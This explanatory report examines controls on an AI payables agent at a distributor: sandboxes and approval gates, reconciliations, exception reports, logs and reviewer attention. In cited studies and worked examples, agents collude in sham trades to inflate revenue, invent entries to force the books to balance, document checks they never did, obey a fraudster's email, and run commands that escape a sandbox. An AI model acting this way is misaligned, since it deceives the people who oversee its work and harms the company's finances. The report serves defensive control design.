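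The final design was more secure, but it also blocked six of the 54 normal tasks, or 11.1%. All six involved places on the computer that the sandbox protected, and the gate blocked no normal tasks. Aligning the sandbox and the gate better might allow some of those tasks to go through. If the distributor's system wrongly held up the same share of its 400 daily payments, about 44 would need attention. At two minutes each, they would take nearly an hour and a half, more time than the controller has.

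Results for payments may be quite different, though. Jing tested commands on one Windows computer and did not consider agents colluding or an agent persuading a human approver. The 7.7% also relies on a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 94 of the commands against the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result and five of those took effect. That rate is similar, at 7.6%, but the simulation had predicted a different five. One command deleted a file on another drive, outside the area the agent was supposed to be able to change.

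The study is good evidence that a company can divide an agent's authority with fairly simple software, but it doesn't show how much payment fraud this would prevent at the distributor.

### Approvals take time

*SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of AI agents that buy, sell and pay, warns that requiring several signatures may introduce too much delay for high-frequency financial operations. A trading agent might lose an opportunity within seconds. The distributor, however, is paying for shelving, and its suppliers probably allow days or weeks for payment, so holding the day's payments until late afternoon would rarely do much harm.

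Labour cost is a stronger objection. Approving each day's 400 payments individually would take about 3,300 hours a year, which would cost the distributor roughly $133,000 at an assumed $40 an hour. A manager could instead release each day's batch with one click, but that wouldn't amount to checking every payment.

Emett's guidance for COSO allows companies to weigh such costs. It recommends human checking in proportion to the risk, based on how large an error could be, how quickly harm could spread and how hard the error would be to detect. In one of Emett's examples, an agent posts reconciliation entries automatically only when its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and the entry breaks no policy, and staff review the rest. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* similarly advises companies to fit human involvement, including segregation of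 duties, to the risk of each use.

So the distributor could reasonably decide against approving every payment by hand. Changes to bank details are rarer and riskier, so this doesn't justify letting the agent make them.

### Can a company create its own excuse?

Some people would say that the distributor has no right to the fallback, because it chose to give one agent conflicting permissions and can revoke them. If that conflict justified weaker controls, a company could replace a properly divided payables department with one agent and then claim that segregation was impractical. PYMNTS describes an emerging rule that nobody should be able to request, approve and execute the same transfer of money. Uniqus likewise suggests that companies never let an agent change bank details without independent authorisation.

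The counterargument is that removing a permission from an agent doesn't remove the work, which someone or something else then has to do. If the company gives each duty to a separate agent, the same AI model may be behind all of them. If it sends everything to the controller, the controller may start approving payments without reading them. The duties would then be formally segregated, but the company might be less safe than if the controller had spent that time investigating a few unusual payments. Uniqus accepts that a smaller company may combine some oversight roles, as long as it remains clear who is responsible for each and who provides independent challenge.

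Each argument is persuasive for different permissions, depending on how much human time the distributor would need each time someone used a permission taken from the agent. The distributor has time to confirm a few changes of bank details. A fixed limit on payments needs hardly any time, except when a genuine payment exceeds it. Approving every routine payment would require new staff. The distributor should therefore have to justify each of the agent's permissions separately, and use compensating controls only for the conflicts that remain.

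Emett's guidance contains no such rule and does not address constraints that an organisation has created for itself. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) describes that guidance as applicable to all entities, so the omission doesn't just affect small firms. The Green Book's phrase "limited personnel or other factors" could cover a badly designed software account as easily as a shortage of staff.

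Emett asks a useful preliminary question, whether generative AI is the right tool for the job. Conventional automation is sometimes more reliable and less risky. The distributor might use an agent to read untidy invoices, but leave a fixed program to compare the amounts and prepare the payments. The distributor would then have fewer agent permissions to justify.

### Who configures the agent, and who checks it?

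Even if the distributor divides the agent's permissions well, somebody can change them. Jing's results assume that the agent cannot alter the gate's rules, but a human administrator presumably can.

The three jobs that matter here are configuring the agent (setting its permissions, limits and standing instructions), instructing it (giving it particular tasks, such as preparing Friday's payments) and reviewing what it has done. If one person does all three jobs, the agent's separate user account can make it look as though two parties took part when only one person made any decisions.

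Suppose a dishonest manager at the distributor tells the agent to treat invoices from a relative's company as matched even when there is no order. The agent posts the invoices and the manager approves the payments. The record shows that the agent proposed each payment and the manager approved it, but the manager controlled both steps.

An honest person may also be a poor reviewer of their own configuration. A controller who has told the agent to ignore price differences below 10% probably won't question an invoice that is 8% too high. The controller may check the agent's work carefully against the rule without asking whether the rule was sensible.

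Emett's advice to separate configuration from review applies here, and Dean Quiambao, a partner at the accounting firm Armanino, recommends the same to CFO Upside. Uniqus adds that one person should write changes to the agent's instructions and another should approve them, because such changes alter how the agent behaves. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes a stricter design, in which one person drafts the rules that govern the agents and two others must sign them before they take effect.

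Software can enforce some of this. In Business Central, the right to configure an agent is separate from the agent's own permissions, and a company can grant it for one agent at a time. But Microsoft says that, from version 28.1, most users can create certain add-on agents by default unless an administrator restricts this. Anyone with the system's broadest set of permissions can configure every agent, and in a very small firm that person is likely to be the owner.

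### One owner and one agent

Suppose a one-person importer uses a similar payables agent but makes only four payments a day. At an average of $1,500 each, that is $1.5 million over 250 working days. The owner could check every payment in eight minutes a day, so the importer has less trouble approving payments than the distributor does, even though it has no staff.

The owner first removes the agent's access to the bank and its right to edit vendor records. The agent reads the invoices, drafts the entries and prepares a list of payments. The owner phones new suppliers, then logs in to the bank and makes the payments personally. A fraudster who emails false bank details now has to fool the owner as well as the agent to get paid.

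This division cost nothing in wages, but the owner still configures the agent, instructs it and reviews its work. Suppose the supplier contracts include handling in the price, but the owner believes that suppliers may charge $40 extra for it and tells the agent to accept the charge. The agent follows the instruction, and the owner sees the charge on each invoice and approves it. If the charge appears on 500 of the year's 1,000 invoices, the importer loses $20,000. Checking every payment doesn't prevent the loss, because the owner has the same mistaken belief when reviewing the invoices.

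A contracted accountant could spend an hour a month comparing some invoices with the contracts and reading a list of changes to the agent's instructions. The accountant would need the contracts themselves, since the owner's summary might repeat the mistake. At an assumed $100 an hour, this would cost $1,200 a year. The importer could also let the accountant configure the agent while the owner reviewed its output, but to separate the duties, the owner would have to give up administrator rights, which many owners would be reluctant to do.

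Deliberate misreporting is harder to prevent. The owner could tell the agent to record a family holiday as freight, then approve the entry. This may not be theft if the owner holds the whole company, but it could mislead a lender or the tax authority. The accountant might notice and object, but the owner chooses what the accountant sees and can end the contract. A lender should therefore trust this arrangement more to catch the owner's mistakes than to catch the owner's dishonesty.

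## What can an independent reconciliation catch in an agent's work?

Even if the distributor takes some permissions away from its payables agent, someone still has to check the work the agent still does. The classic check is a reconciliation, which compares two records of the same transactions. A reviewer can see that the bank paid out $1,500 that the ledger doesn't show without knowing how the agent reached its decisions. But a reconciliation can only reveal errors that make the two records differ.

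Payables departments commonly use three such comparisons. Each requires a record the agent can't write to and a person or system outside the agent's process to do the comparing.

### The bank's record

A bank reconciliation compares the cash account in the ledger with the bank statement. Suppose the distributor's controller does one for the end of March:

1. The controller downloads the statement with a bank login that the agent doesn't have. The balance is $2,140,000.
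2. The controller matches each withdrawal and deposit to a ledger entry by amount, date and reference.
3. Some ledger entries haven't reached the bank yet. The agent sent $600,000 of payments on the last afternoon of March, so the controller subtracts them. A customer's deposit of $45,000 is also in transit, so the controller adds it. The adjusted bank balance is $1,585,000.
4. One bank entry hasn't reached the ledger. The ledger balance is $1,585,200 because nobody has recorded a $200 bank charge. Recording it brings the ledger to $1,585,000 as well.
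5. The controller investigates anything still unmatched and checks in April that the items in transit arrived. Without this check, an invented deposit "in transit" could explain away a real shortfall.

The two balances can agree despite errors, because equal errors in opposite directions cancel out, so the controller also needs to match individual items. The agent makes about 8,300 payments a month, and matching them by hand would take 278 hours at two minutes each, so a fixed program would have to match the routine items and leave the rest to the controller. The program should get its data straight from the bank and the ledger, since a file the agent prepared might leave something out. Another AI model could do the matching instead, but it might share the agent's weaknesses.

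### The supplier's record

A vendor-statement reconciliation compares the ledger account for one supplier with that supplier's own list of invoices, credits and payments received. The controller asks the supplier for the statement, matches it line by line, allows for items in transit, such as a payment sent yesterday, and asks about any remaining differences. The supplier keeps this list for its own purposes and has a strong reason to notice when a customer hasn't paid.

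The statement is independent evidence only if the supplier is real and the controller receives it unaltered. Because the distributor's agent reads the invoice mailbox and can edit vendor records, suppliers should send statements to a different address. The controller should also take the supplier's contact details from a source the agent can't change, such as a signed contract. Otherwise, a fraudster who replaced the supplier's email address along with its bank details could send the controller a fake statement that shows no problems.

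### The order and the delivery

Suppose the distributor uses a three-way match when it orders ten shelving units at $150 each. The warehouse counts and records ten units on arrival, and the supplier bills for ten at $150 each. The system compares the quantities on the order, the delivery record and the invoice, and the prices on the order and the invoice. A well-designed system also marks the ten units as billed, so a second invoice for them will fail the match.

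The match normally happens before payment, although someone can repeat it later. It is independent only if the agent can't create or edit orders or delivery records. Otherwise, the agent could clear a blocked invoice by entering the missing delivery. The distributor's agent also does the matching, so a fixed program or a clerk would have to repeat it from the original documents.

### Four faults, three checks

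Suppose four things go wrong at the distributor:

- **Missing payment:** The agent pays a supplier $1,500 but doesn't record the payment in the ledger.
- **Duplicate payment:** A supplier emails an invoice, then sends a reminder with a copy attached. The agent enters both as separate invoices, pays each and records both payments.
- **Changed bank details:** A fraudster persuades the agent to change a supplier's bank details, and the agent pays a genuine invoice into the fraudster's account.
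- **Invented entry:** The agent has failed to record eight payments of $1,500, so the ledger shows $12,000 more cash than the bank does. The agent removes the difference by posting $12,000 of "bank charges" that the bank never made.

The table assumes that somebody outside the process does each check properly, using records that the agent can't alter.

| Fault | Does the bank reconciliation reveal it? | Does the vendor-statement reconciliation reveal it? | Does the three-way match reveal it? |
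|---|---|---|---|
| Missing payment | Yes. A withdrawal has no ledger entry | Yes. The supplier lists a payment that the ledger lacks | No. The match doesn't cover payments |
| Duplicate payment | No. Two withdrawals match two entries | Yes. The supplier lists one invoice and two payments | Yes, if the system tracks which goods suppliers have already billed |
| Changed bank details | No. The withdrawal matches the entry | Yes. The supplier lists the invoice as unpaid | No. The order, delivery and invoice are all genuine |
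| Invented entry | Only if the controller matches individual items | Partly. Suppliers list the eight missing payments, but nothing points to the false charge | No. The entry has no invoice to match |

The result for the duplicate payment depends on how the agent made the mistake. If it had entered the invoice once and paid it twice, the three-way match would have tested only one invoice and found nothing wrong. The ledger and the supplier's statement would both show that the supplier owed the distributor $1,500, so reconciling them would reveal no difference. The controller would have to notice that a supplier shouldn't normally owe its customer money.

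An invented entry can also bypass the bank account. If the agent made up a $12,000 credit note to make a supplier's account balance, no cash would move and the bank reconciliation would be unaffected. The supplier's statement would reveal it, because the supplier would have no record of the credit.

Vendor statements do best in this example, but they cover only suppliers that reply to the controller's request. The three-way match reveals one of the four faults, yet it may be the best defence against a fictitious supplier. A fraudster can write a statement that agrees with the ledger, and the bank will confirm that the payment went out. But if the purchasing department and the warehouse keep their own records, those records will contain no order and no delivery.

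### Why a wrong payment agrees with the bank

Suppose the adjusted bank balance and the ledger balance are both $1,585,000. The agent sends $1,500 to a fraudster and records it as a payment to the real supplier. Both balances fall to $1,583,500, so they still agree, as they would if the payment were $900,000.

The agent can't edit the bank statement, but every supplier payment on it began as an instruction from the agent. The statement is therefore good evidence that the money left the account, but not that the distributor owed it to the recipient. To find the fraud from bank data, the controller would have to compare the recipients' account numbers with those the suppliers had confirmed by telephone.

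Totals can also agree when individual entries are wrong. *Staying on Task* (2026), a paper on whether AI models can repeat simple steps reliably over long tasks, gives the example of a payables agent working through 20,000 invoice lines. The agent might drop one invoice or shift every later decision onto the wrong record. If the distributor's agent posted each payment to the next supplier's account, total payments would still equal total withdrawals, but the suppliers' statements would show differences in one account after another.

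A supplier's statement is useful partly because the supplier and the customer have opposing interests. If both sides benefit from the same misleading figure, their records can agree even though the figure is misleading. *CoffeeBench* (2026) describes a simulated market in which AI agents run coffee businesses. An agent built on GPT-6 Astra, with a revenue target of $20,000, proposed that it and a rival roaster each sell the other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 per kg, about 33 times the most that consumers would pay. Each could then have reported $30,000 of revenue without being any better off.

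A rival roaster built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused this kind of trade, but when both roasters used GPT-6 Astra, they carried it out in every run. Comparing their statements would presumably have revealed nothing, since both had recorded the same sales. The distributor's agent may lack a similar incentive because it has no revenue target. But a company that relies on vendor statements should consider whether any supplier could gain from agreeing to a false record.

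### How well do AI models keep books?

These blind spots matter more when an agent makes mistakes often. Penrose Labs, a research team, ran a well-known early test called AccountingBench. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), Penrose asked AI models to close the books of a real software company using a year of its financial data, and compared the results with those of a certified public accountant (CPA).

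After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the CPA's. Later, the overall balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models sometimes recorded transactions before they fully understood the source data, then struggled to correct their mistakes and eventually gave up. Each month's closing balance is the next month's opening balance, so an uncorrected error carries forward. At the distributor, a controller who explained every difference each month would stop at least some errors from accumulating.

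AI models have improved a lot since then, but the larger tests from 2026 don't repeat the month-by-month design. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) uses ten fictional companies, each frozen at a single month-end, so its results can't show whether newer models still drift over a year.

Researchers gave nine models 160 accounting tasks, including 61 reconciliations, and ran each model eight times on every task. Claude Fable 5 did best on the reconciliations, meeting 59.4% of the marking criteria, and GPT-5.6 Sol met 55.3%. Across all the tasks, no model was fully correct in all eight attempts more than 2.6% of the time. These scores probably understate how models would do on routine work, because the researchers chose tasks from companies on which earlier models had scored badly.

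A reconciliation can mislead the model that performs it. In one example, a law firm had recorded $23,500 paid to outside lawyers on a client's case as an ordinary expense instead of an asset. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, compared the detailed list of costs advanced to clients with the matching account in the general ledger and found that both totaled $0.00. It suggested relabelling $2,950 of other items and concluded that the ledger needed no adjustment. The two records agreed because the $23,500 was missing from both. The model had not opened the document that explained how to treat the cost.

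The researchers also examined 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models. Most of the failures were errors of reasoning, and none came from misusing software tools. In one, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written authorisation and released $15,000 of restricted money. An agent that misjudges authority this way could also accept an email as enough reason to change a supplier's bank details.

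A more recent result is far more favourable to AI. Barton (2026) reports in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* that Mercor, which built APEX-Accounting with the finance software firm Ramp, hired 12 licensed CPAs to do simplified versions of four of APEX-Accounting's month-end tasks. The accountants averaged about five and a half years' experience and scored about 37%, with most attempts taking between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes.

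The test suited the model. Barton points out that the tasks rewarded close attention to instructions and that one overlooked number could ruin a score. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no prior knowledge of the company. Twenty attempts are too few to rule out rare errors. An agent that got 0.6% of its payments wrong, enough to reach the distributor's materiality threshold in a year, would still have an 89% chance of making 20 payments without an error.

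Even so, the result weakens the argument that a person should do the reconciliation because people make fewer mistakes. The stronger argument is that the controller can use evidence the agent doesn't have. An agent that never made an arithmetic error would still pay a fraudster if the vendor record contained the fraudster's account number.

Software companies have published their own tests, which deserve some caution because the companies sell accounting products. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026) reports that no model scored above 85%. According to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*, models with good arithmetic tended to score over 90% on the benchmark's bank reconciliation tasks, while those that invented intermediate steps or forgot deposits in transit did very badly. In the distributor's March reconciliation, forgetting the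 deposit in transit would create a false difference of $45,000.

*GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper* (Kurkiewicz, 2026) describes a smaller test on real books, in which a model entered a quarter's transactions for a small British business and prepared its tax return. The net tax due was off by only 7 pence. But the quarter had just 59 transactions, and the distributor's agent makes nearly seven times as many payments in a day. People had also already found the invoices and written notes on anything the documents didn't explain.

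### What happens when a model is told to make the books balance?

An agent that has to remove a difference may find a false explanation more easily than the true one. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar by giving six models bundles of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents for fictional businesses. The models had to write the ledger entries and produce a balance sheet. In 230 of the 710 cases, the documents contradicted each other, and the correct response was to report the contradiction and leave the balance sheet empty.

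The best model, GPT-5, produced an exactly correct balance sheet in about 46% of the ordinary cases. Several other models' entries were more accurate than their balance sheets. DeepSeek Chat's own balance sheet was right in only 6.7% of cases, but when the researchers' program added up the model's entries, the result was right in 47.3%. A company can avoid many such errors by leaving the addition to ordinary software.

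The researchers then told three of the models where their balance sheets disagreed with their entries and gave them one chance to revise. Accuracy in the ordinary cases rose by 30 to 33 percentage points, but the models became worse at identifying contradictory documents, by 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 13 for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers suggest that the feedback pushed the models to reconcile the figures when they should have questioned the documents.

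This part of the study included only 23 contradictory cases, so the fall of 52 points represents 12 cases. The fall for Gemini was not statistically significant. The models tested are also weaker than the best available now. The study also doesn't measure how often a model invents an entry to force a balance. Across the 480 ordinary cases, Gemini 3 Flash made 584 entries that didn't belong in the ledger, but some may have come from misreading irrelevant documents that the researchers had included.

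If the controller finds that the ledger and the bank differ by $12,000, the controller should record the difference before asking the agent about it. The agent can suggest an explanation, but someone else should check it against the bank's record and post the correction. If the controller simply tells the agent to fix the difference, the agent may add a false charge that makes the next reconciliation agree.

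### The cost that nobody recorded

Some errors leave no record for a reconciliation to compare. Emett's guidance for COSO describes one such case, "The Vanishing Accrual", in which an accounting team used generative AI to record accruals based on past invoices. An accrual records a cost that a company has incurred but not yet been billed for. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the system didn't detect the change and failed to record the monthly cost.

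Suppose the same thing happens at the distributor with a haulage firm that does $30,000 of work a month. In April, the firm sends no invoice and the agent makes no payment, so the bank and the ledger agree. The haulage firm's statement shows no April invoice, and the three-way match has no invoice to test. A list of deliveries that suppliers haven't yet billed might reveal a missing cost for goods, but haulage may not leave a warehouse record. By the end of May, the accounts omit $60,000 of costs, and none of the three checks has shown a discrepancy.

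The team in COSO's case found the omission through variance analysis, which compares recorded figures with expected ones. A haulage cost of zero stands out if the company normally spends $30,000. The team found the error at month-end, which delayed the close and contributed to an adjustment the following month. It then added alerts for changes in billing patterns and had the controller review the system's accrual rules at each close. It also required a person to investigate immediately any variance above set limits.

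Variance analysis would be much less useful for a supplier the distributor used only occasionally, since the controller would have no reason to expect a bill in any particular month.

### Repeating the work by hand

A company might also let the agent do the bank reconciliation. In Emett's example, the agent automatically posts only high-confidence matches. Several people must approve any change to the confidence threshold, and staff then check a sample of the entries. This guards against gradually lowering the threshold to clear a backlog. But a confidence score measures only how well two records match, and both payments of the duplicated invoice would match their ledger entries perfectly.

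A bad setting can also produce too many exceptions. In another of the examples written for COSO, a company used generative AI to match sales and purchases between its subsidiaries. An incorrect currency setting made the system flag many matches as exceptions, which delayed the month-end close by two days. That error was at least easy to notice, whereas a setting that accepted false matches might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

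The guidance therefore recommends that staff repeat reconciliations manually from time to time. It also distinguishes between a manager who approves matches using only the AI's output and one who redoes some or all of the matching. When a manager uses only the AI's output, the company is relying on the AI as part of its control and needs evidence that the AI works, including records of its version and configuration. A manager who redoes the matching has separate evidence of whether the matches are right.

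At the distributor, the controller could spend an hour on this, starting with 15 withdrawals from the bank's statement and looking for each in the ledger, which can reveal payments that the agent never recorded. The controller could then choose 15 cash entries from the ledger and look for each in the bank's records, which can reveal entries that the agent invented. The controller should do the matching before looking at the agent's version, and shouldn't pick items from the agent's list of completed matches, because a payment that the agent left out would never appear there.

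A sample of thirty items out of thousands would usually miss a rare error, so it mainly tests whether the agent's matching works. To test whether the payments were right, the controller would also have to trace some of them back to the order, the delivery record and the supplier's confirmed bank details.

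## Can a manager's review of logs and exception reports keep up with an agent?

The distributor's controller has an hour each day to trace the agent's payments back to their orders, delivery records and confirmed bank details. That is enough time for 30 of the 400 payments, and tracing all of them would take more than 13 hours. The review's effectiveness depends on which 30 payments the controller checks and how many of their errors the controller notices.

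### What 30 payments can show

Suppose 0.5% of the agent's payments are wrong, which is two a day on average, and the controller picks 30 at random. If p is the share of payments that are wrong and n is the number the controller reads, the chance of seeing at least one wrong payment is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each payment has a probability p of being wrong, the chance that all n payments the controller reads in a day are right is (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.005 and n at 30, that chance is about 86%, so the controller would see no errors on about six days out of seven. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the controller would have to read 598 payments, which would take 20 working days. The agent would make about 40 wrong payments in that time.

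By reading 7,500 payments over a year, the controller would come across 37 or 38 of the 500 wrong ones. That is enough to show that the agent has a persistent fault, and fixing it may prevent many more errors. But the controller would still have to search for the other 460 or so wrong payments to recover the money.

Random sampling is much worse at finding a single large error. If the agent sends $90,000 to the wrong company on Tuesday, Tuesday's sample has a 7.5% chance of including that payment. Later samples can't catch it, because each day's sample is drawn only from that day's payments.

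The controller could instead read the ten largest payments every day and choose 20 at random from the rest. The $90,000 payment would then always be among the 30. But if errors occur only among the smaller payments, the controller's chance of seeing an error in a day would fall from 14% to just under 10%.

Auditors use a more gradual version called monetary-unit sampling, which selects dollars instead of payments. The controller lists the day's payments with a running total, starts at a random point and selects the payment containing each 20,000th dollar from there. On a day with $600,000 of payments, this gives about 30 selections. A payment of $20,000 or more is always selected, one of $10,000 has a 50% chance, and one of $1,500 has the same 7.5% chance as before.

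Choosing which payments to review by their value does little to catch a fraudster who redirects the payment of an ordinary $1,500 invoice. The controller needs a reason other than size to look at that payment.

### How an exception report works

An exception report can supply such reasons, because a fixed program tests every payment against its rules. The distributor might start with four rules, listing a payment if:

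- the supplier's bank details changed in the previous 30 days;
- the agent created the vendor record in the previous 30 days;
- another payment of the same amount went to the same supplier in the previous 60 days;
- the payment exceeds $10,000.

The program reads all 400 payments, so it can find far more wrong payments than a random sample would. If the rules caught 80% of wrong payments, the report would list an average of 1.6 a day, compared with 0.15 in a random sample of 30.

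The 80% is an assumption, and it holds only for faults that somebody foresaw. The first rule won't catch a fraudster who changes a supplier's bank details and waits 31 days. An agent that pays a separate freight charge when the contract price already includes freight breaks none of the four rules. Rules that suit human clerks may also not suit an agent. The Washington auditor's report of entries posted outside working hours makes sense for a clerk who works fixed hours, but an agent may post entries every night, and the report would list them all.

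The controller should keep checking some payments at random and add a rule whenever one reveals a new kind of fault. The agent shouldn't be able to change the rules or mark an item as resolved.

False alarms limit how many rules the company can use. If the rules also listed 5% of the correct payments, the daily report would contain about 20 false alarms and one or two real errors. The controller would need more than three and a half hours to investigate them at ten minutes each. If the company cut the false alarms to 1% of correct payments without losing any real errors, the investigations would take about 56 minutes. That would leave time to read two random payments a day. At that rate, the controller would need more than a year to read 598 payments.

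Leaving out changes of bank details that somebody has already confirmed by telephone can reduce false alarms in exception reports. Raising the limits is riskier, because it also drops real errors from the reports.

### Too many alarms, too little information

People who get too many requests for attention tend to stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents and computer files and finds that weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a technical command but not what it would do to the files.

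Some software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, had stopped reviewing information about what their agents did because of time pressure, fatigue or the amount of information. An exception report can at least make each item quick to judge if it gives the controller specific details to check, such as "bank account changed two days before payment, no telephone confirmation" rather than "vendor record updated".

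Users who give an agent more freedom may still pay it as much attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. These users may have learned which actions deserve their attention.

A shorter list may not be enough on its own, though. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who decided on all 18 approved 40.3% of those seven and spent about eight seconds on each decision. A second group decided on only ten, because an AI model had cleared eight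 of the legitimate actions. That group approved 46.1% of the same seven, so removing routine decisions did not noticeably improve their judgement.

Yan's participants approved small imaginary purchases in advance, with none of their own money at risk. A controller who must answer for a missing $1,500 would probably take longer than eight seconds. Still, the distributor shouldn't assume that a controller with only six exceptions will investigate them all properly.

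### What makes a log usable as evidence

A log is a record of who did what and when, written as events happen. Suppose a fraudster's email persuades the agent to change a supplier's bank details, and the controller later finds these entries:

| Time | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:12 | User "payables-agent" changed the supplier's bank account from one ending 4471 to one ending 9038 | Accounting system |
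| Monday 09:12 | "Supplier confirmed the new bank details" | The agent |
| Tuesday 14:05 | User "payables-agent" cleared the supplier's invoice for payment | Accounting system |
| Tuesday 15:30 | User "payables-agent" sent $1,500 to the account ending 9038 | Bank |

The only sign of a check is the second entry, which the agent wrote. The "confirmation" was the fraudster's own email. The other three entries are automatic system records, and they show that one user changed the account, cleared the invoice and sent the money. A controller who read only the agent's summary would have no reason to worry.

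A reviewer should therefore first establish who wrote each entry. The company may also not hold the entries it needs. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop of 30 experts, who warned that another organisation may control the logs and that a supervisor may see only the final result of a long chain of steps. If the distributor rents its agent from a software company, the contract should entitle the distributor to the full logs for as long as its auditor might want them.

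The agent must also be unable to alter the log. Its account should not have permission to edit or delete entries, and the system should promptly copy each entry to storage that accepts additions but not changes. Some systems also add a short code to each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous code. If someone edits an old entry, the codes no longer match. A person who can rewrite the whole log could recalculate every code, so someone outside the process should regularly save a copy of the latest one. These measures don't detect entries that were false when the agent wrote them.

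A log can be unaltered and still have gaps, as the shared record did in Jing's tests. Numbering the entries makes some gaps visible. The controller can also compare the number and total of payments in the log with the bank's figures. If the log had 397 payments and the bank had 400, there would be three to explain. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) argues more generally that the completeness of such a record is itself a claim that somebody independent has to test. Even a complete record of one system can't rule out activity outside that system.

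Finally, the log should record separately who started each transaction and who authorised it. In the example, the log is useful because it shows that the same user did both. If the controller sometimes approved payments through the agent's login, nobody could later tell the controller's decisions from the agent's. Each agent and each person therefore needs a separate login.

Gong and colleagues also recommend keeping evidence from before and after each action. The earlier evidence includes the limit that applied, the policy version and who approved the payment. The later evidence includes the bank's confirmation, the accounting entry and proof that the company received what it paid for. The controller needs both to show that someone had authority to pay and that the right payment followed.

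### The agent's own account of its reasons

Many agents can write a sentence or two explaining each decision, but the explanation comes from the same model whose work the controller is checking. Controllers may be tempted to review these explanations because they are much easier to read than a list of system entries.

Gong and colleagues deal with this by keeping two separate records. When their system allows or refuses a payment, an ordinary program records the reason as a fixed code, such as one for a missing approval. The AI model can add an explanation, but it doesn't affect the decision or count as the record of it. They tested the design on 48 invented cases without a live AI model, so the results show that the mechanism works as intended but are little evidence of how it would perform in a real company.

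An AI agent's explanation can make a wrong decision more convincing. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) examined an agent that investigated possible frauds and could reach a different verdict from a separate detection program. It concludes that the agent's coherent reasons led to misplaced confidence and did not indicate better judgement.

An agent may also describe a check it couldn't properly carry out. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), auditors compared audit papers written by AI agents with papers written by auditors. Some agents lacked the information a procedure required and wrote up the work anyway, using whatever they had. One procedure covered transactions after the year-end, but the agent documented transactions from the year itself. If the distributor's agent notes that it "checked the delivery record", the controller should open that record.

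The controller can still use the explanations to decide where to look. If the agent noted that it had accepted new bank details "as confirmed in the supplier's email", anyone who knew that an email isn't enough to verify such a change would see a serious weakness.

### How many errors do people notice?

The sampling figures assumed that the controller recognises every error in the payments they review, which research on automation bias suggests is optimistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The report adds that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the software's design and how accountable people are.

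*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to checking invoices. The researchers asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Participants believed an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them and planted the errors.

Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of errors where the figure came from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of the errors that they had to apply the task's rules to spot, such as the rule that a figure had to cover the whole company. At the distributor, a mistyped amount would resemble the first kind of error, and paying for freight that the contract price already included would resemble the third.

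If a reviewer notices only a share d of the errors, p × d replaces p in the formula. The table applies Beck and colleagues' rates to the distributor, still assuming that 0.5% of payments are wrong.

| Share of errors noticed | Chance of noticing one in a day's 30 payments | Payments needed for a 95% chance | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the earlier assumption) | 14.0% | 598 | 20 |
| 82% (swapped digits) | 11.6% | 730 | 25 |
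| 77% (wrong row or column) | 10.9% | 777 | 26 |
| 31% (breach of a rule) | 4.5% | 1,932 | 65 |

These rates may be too low for a controller, who knows the suppliers and the rules far better than the participants knew emissions reporting. They may also be too high, because the participants had the figure and its source on one screen, and four of the seven scored figures were wrong. The controller would go days without seeing an error and may be less alert as a result.

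A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no real difference. People who were more sceptical of AI did better, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures. When participants had to supply the right figure after rejecting a wrong one, they rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong. So if the distributor's software lets the controller approve a payment with one click but requires a form to reject it, the company should expect fewer rejections.

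Closer review doesn't help if the reviewer checks the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks to do with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the supplied automatic tests didn't reveal. Participants failed to fix 43 of these 71 faults, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence in the result four or five out of five.

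In 65 of the 71 cases, they tried to check the work beyond running the supplied tests, but in 23 of those they took only a general step, such as asking the agent to check its own work. One task was to calculate a customer's balance, and the faulty program ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero.

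The distributor's controller could make the same mistake by carefully comparing the amounts on 30 invoices with the amounts paid, which can't reveal a changed bank account. For each fault that worries the company, the controller needs to know which document would reveal it and check that document.

Feedback seemed to help participants fix hidden faults. After they saw how their first solutions had done, the share they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain some of this. A recent failure may also make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after an obvious one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 faults were spread across just six people, so this is weak evidence.

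### Would an experienced accountant do better?

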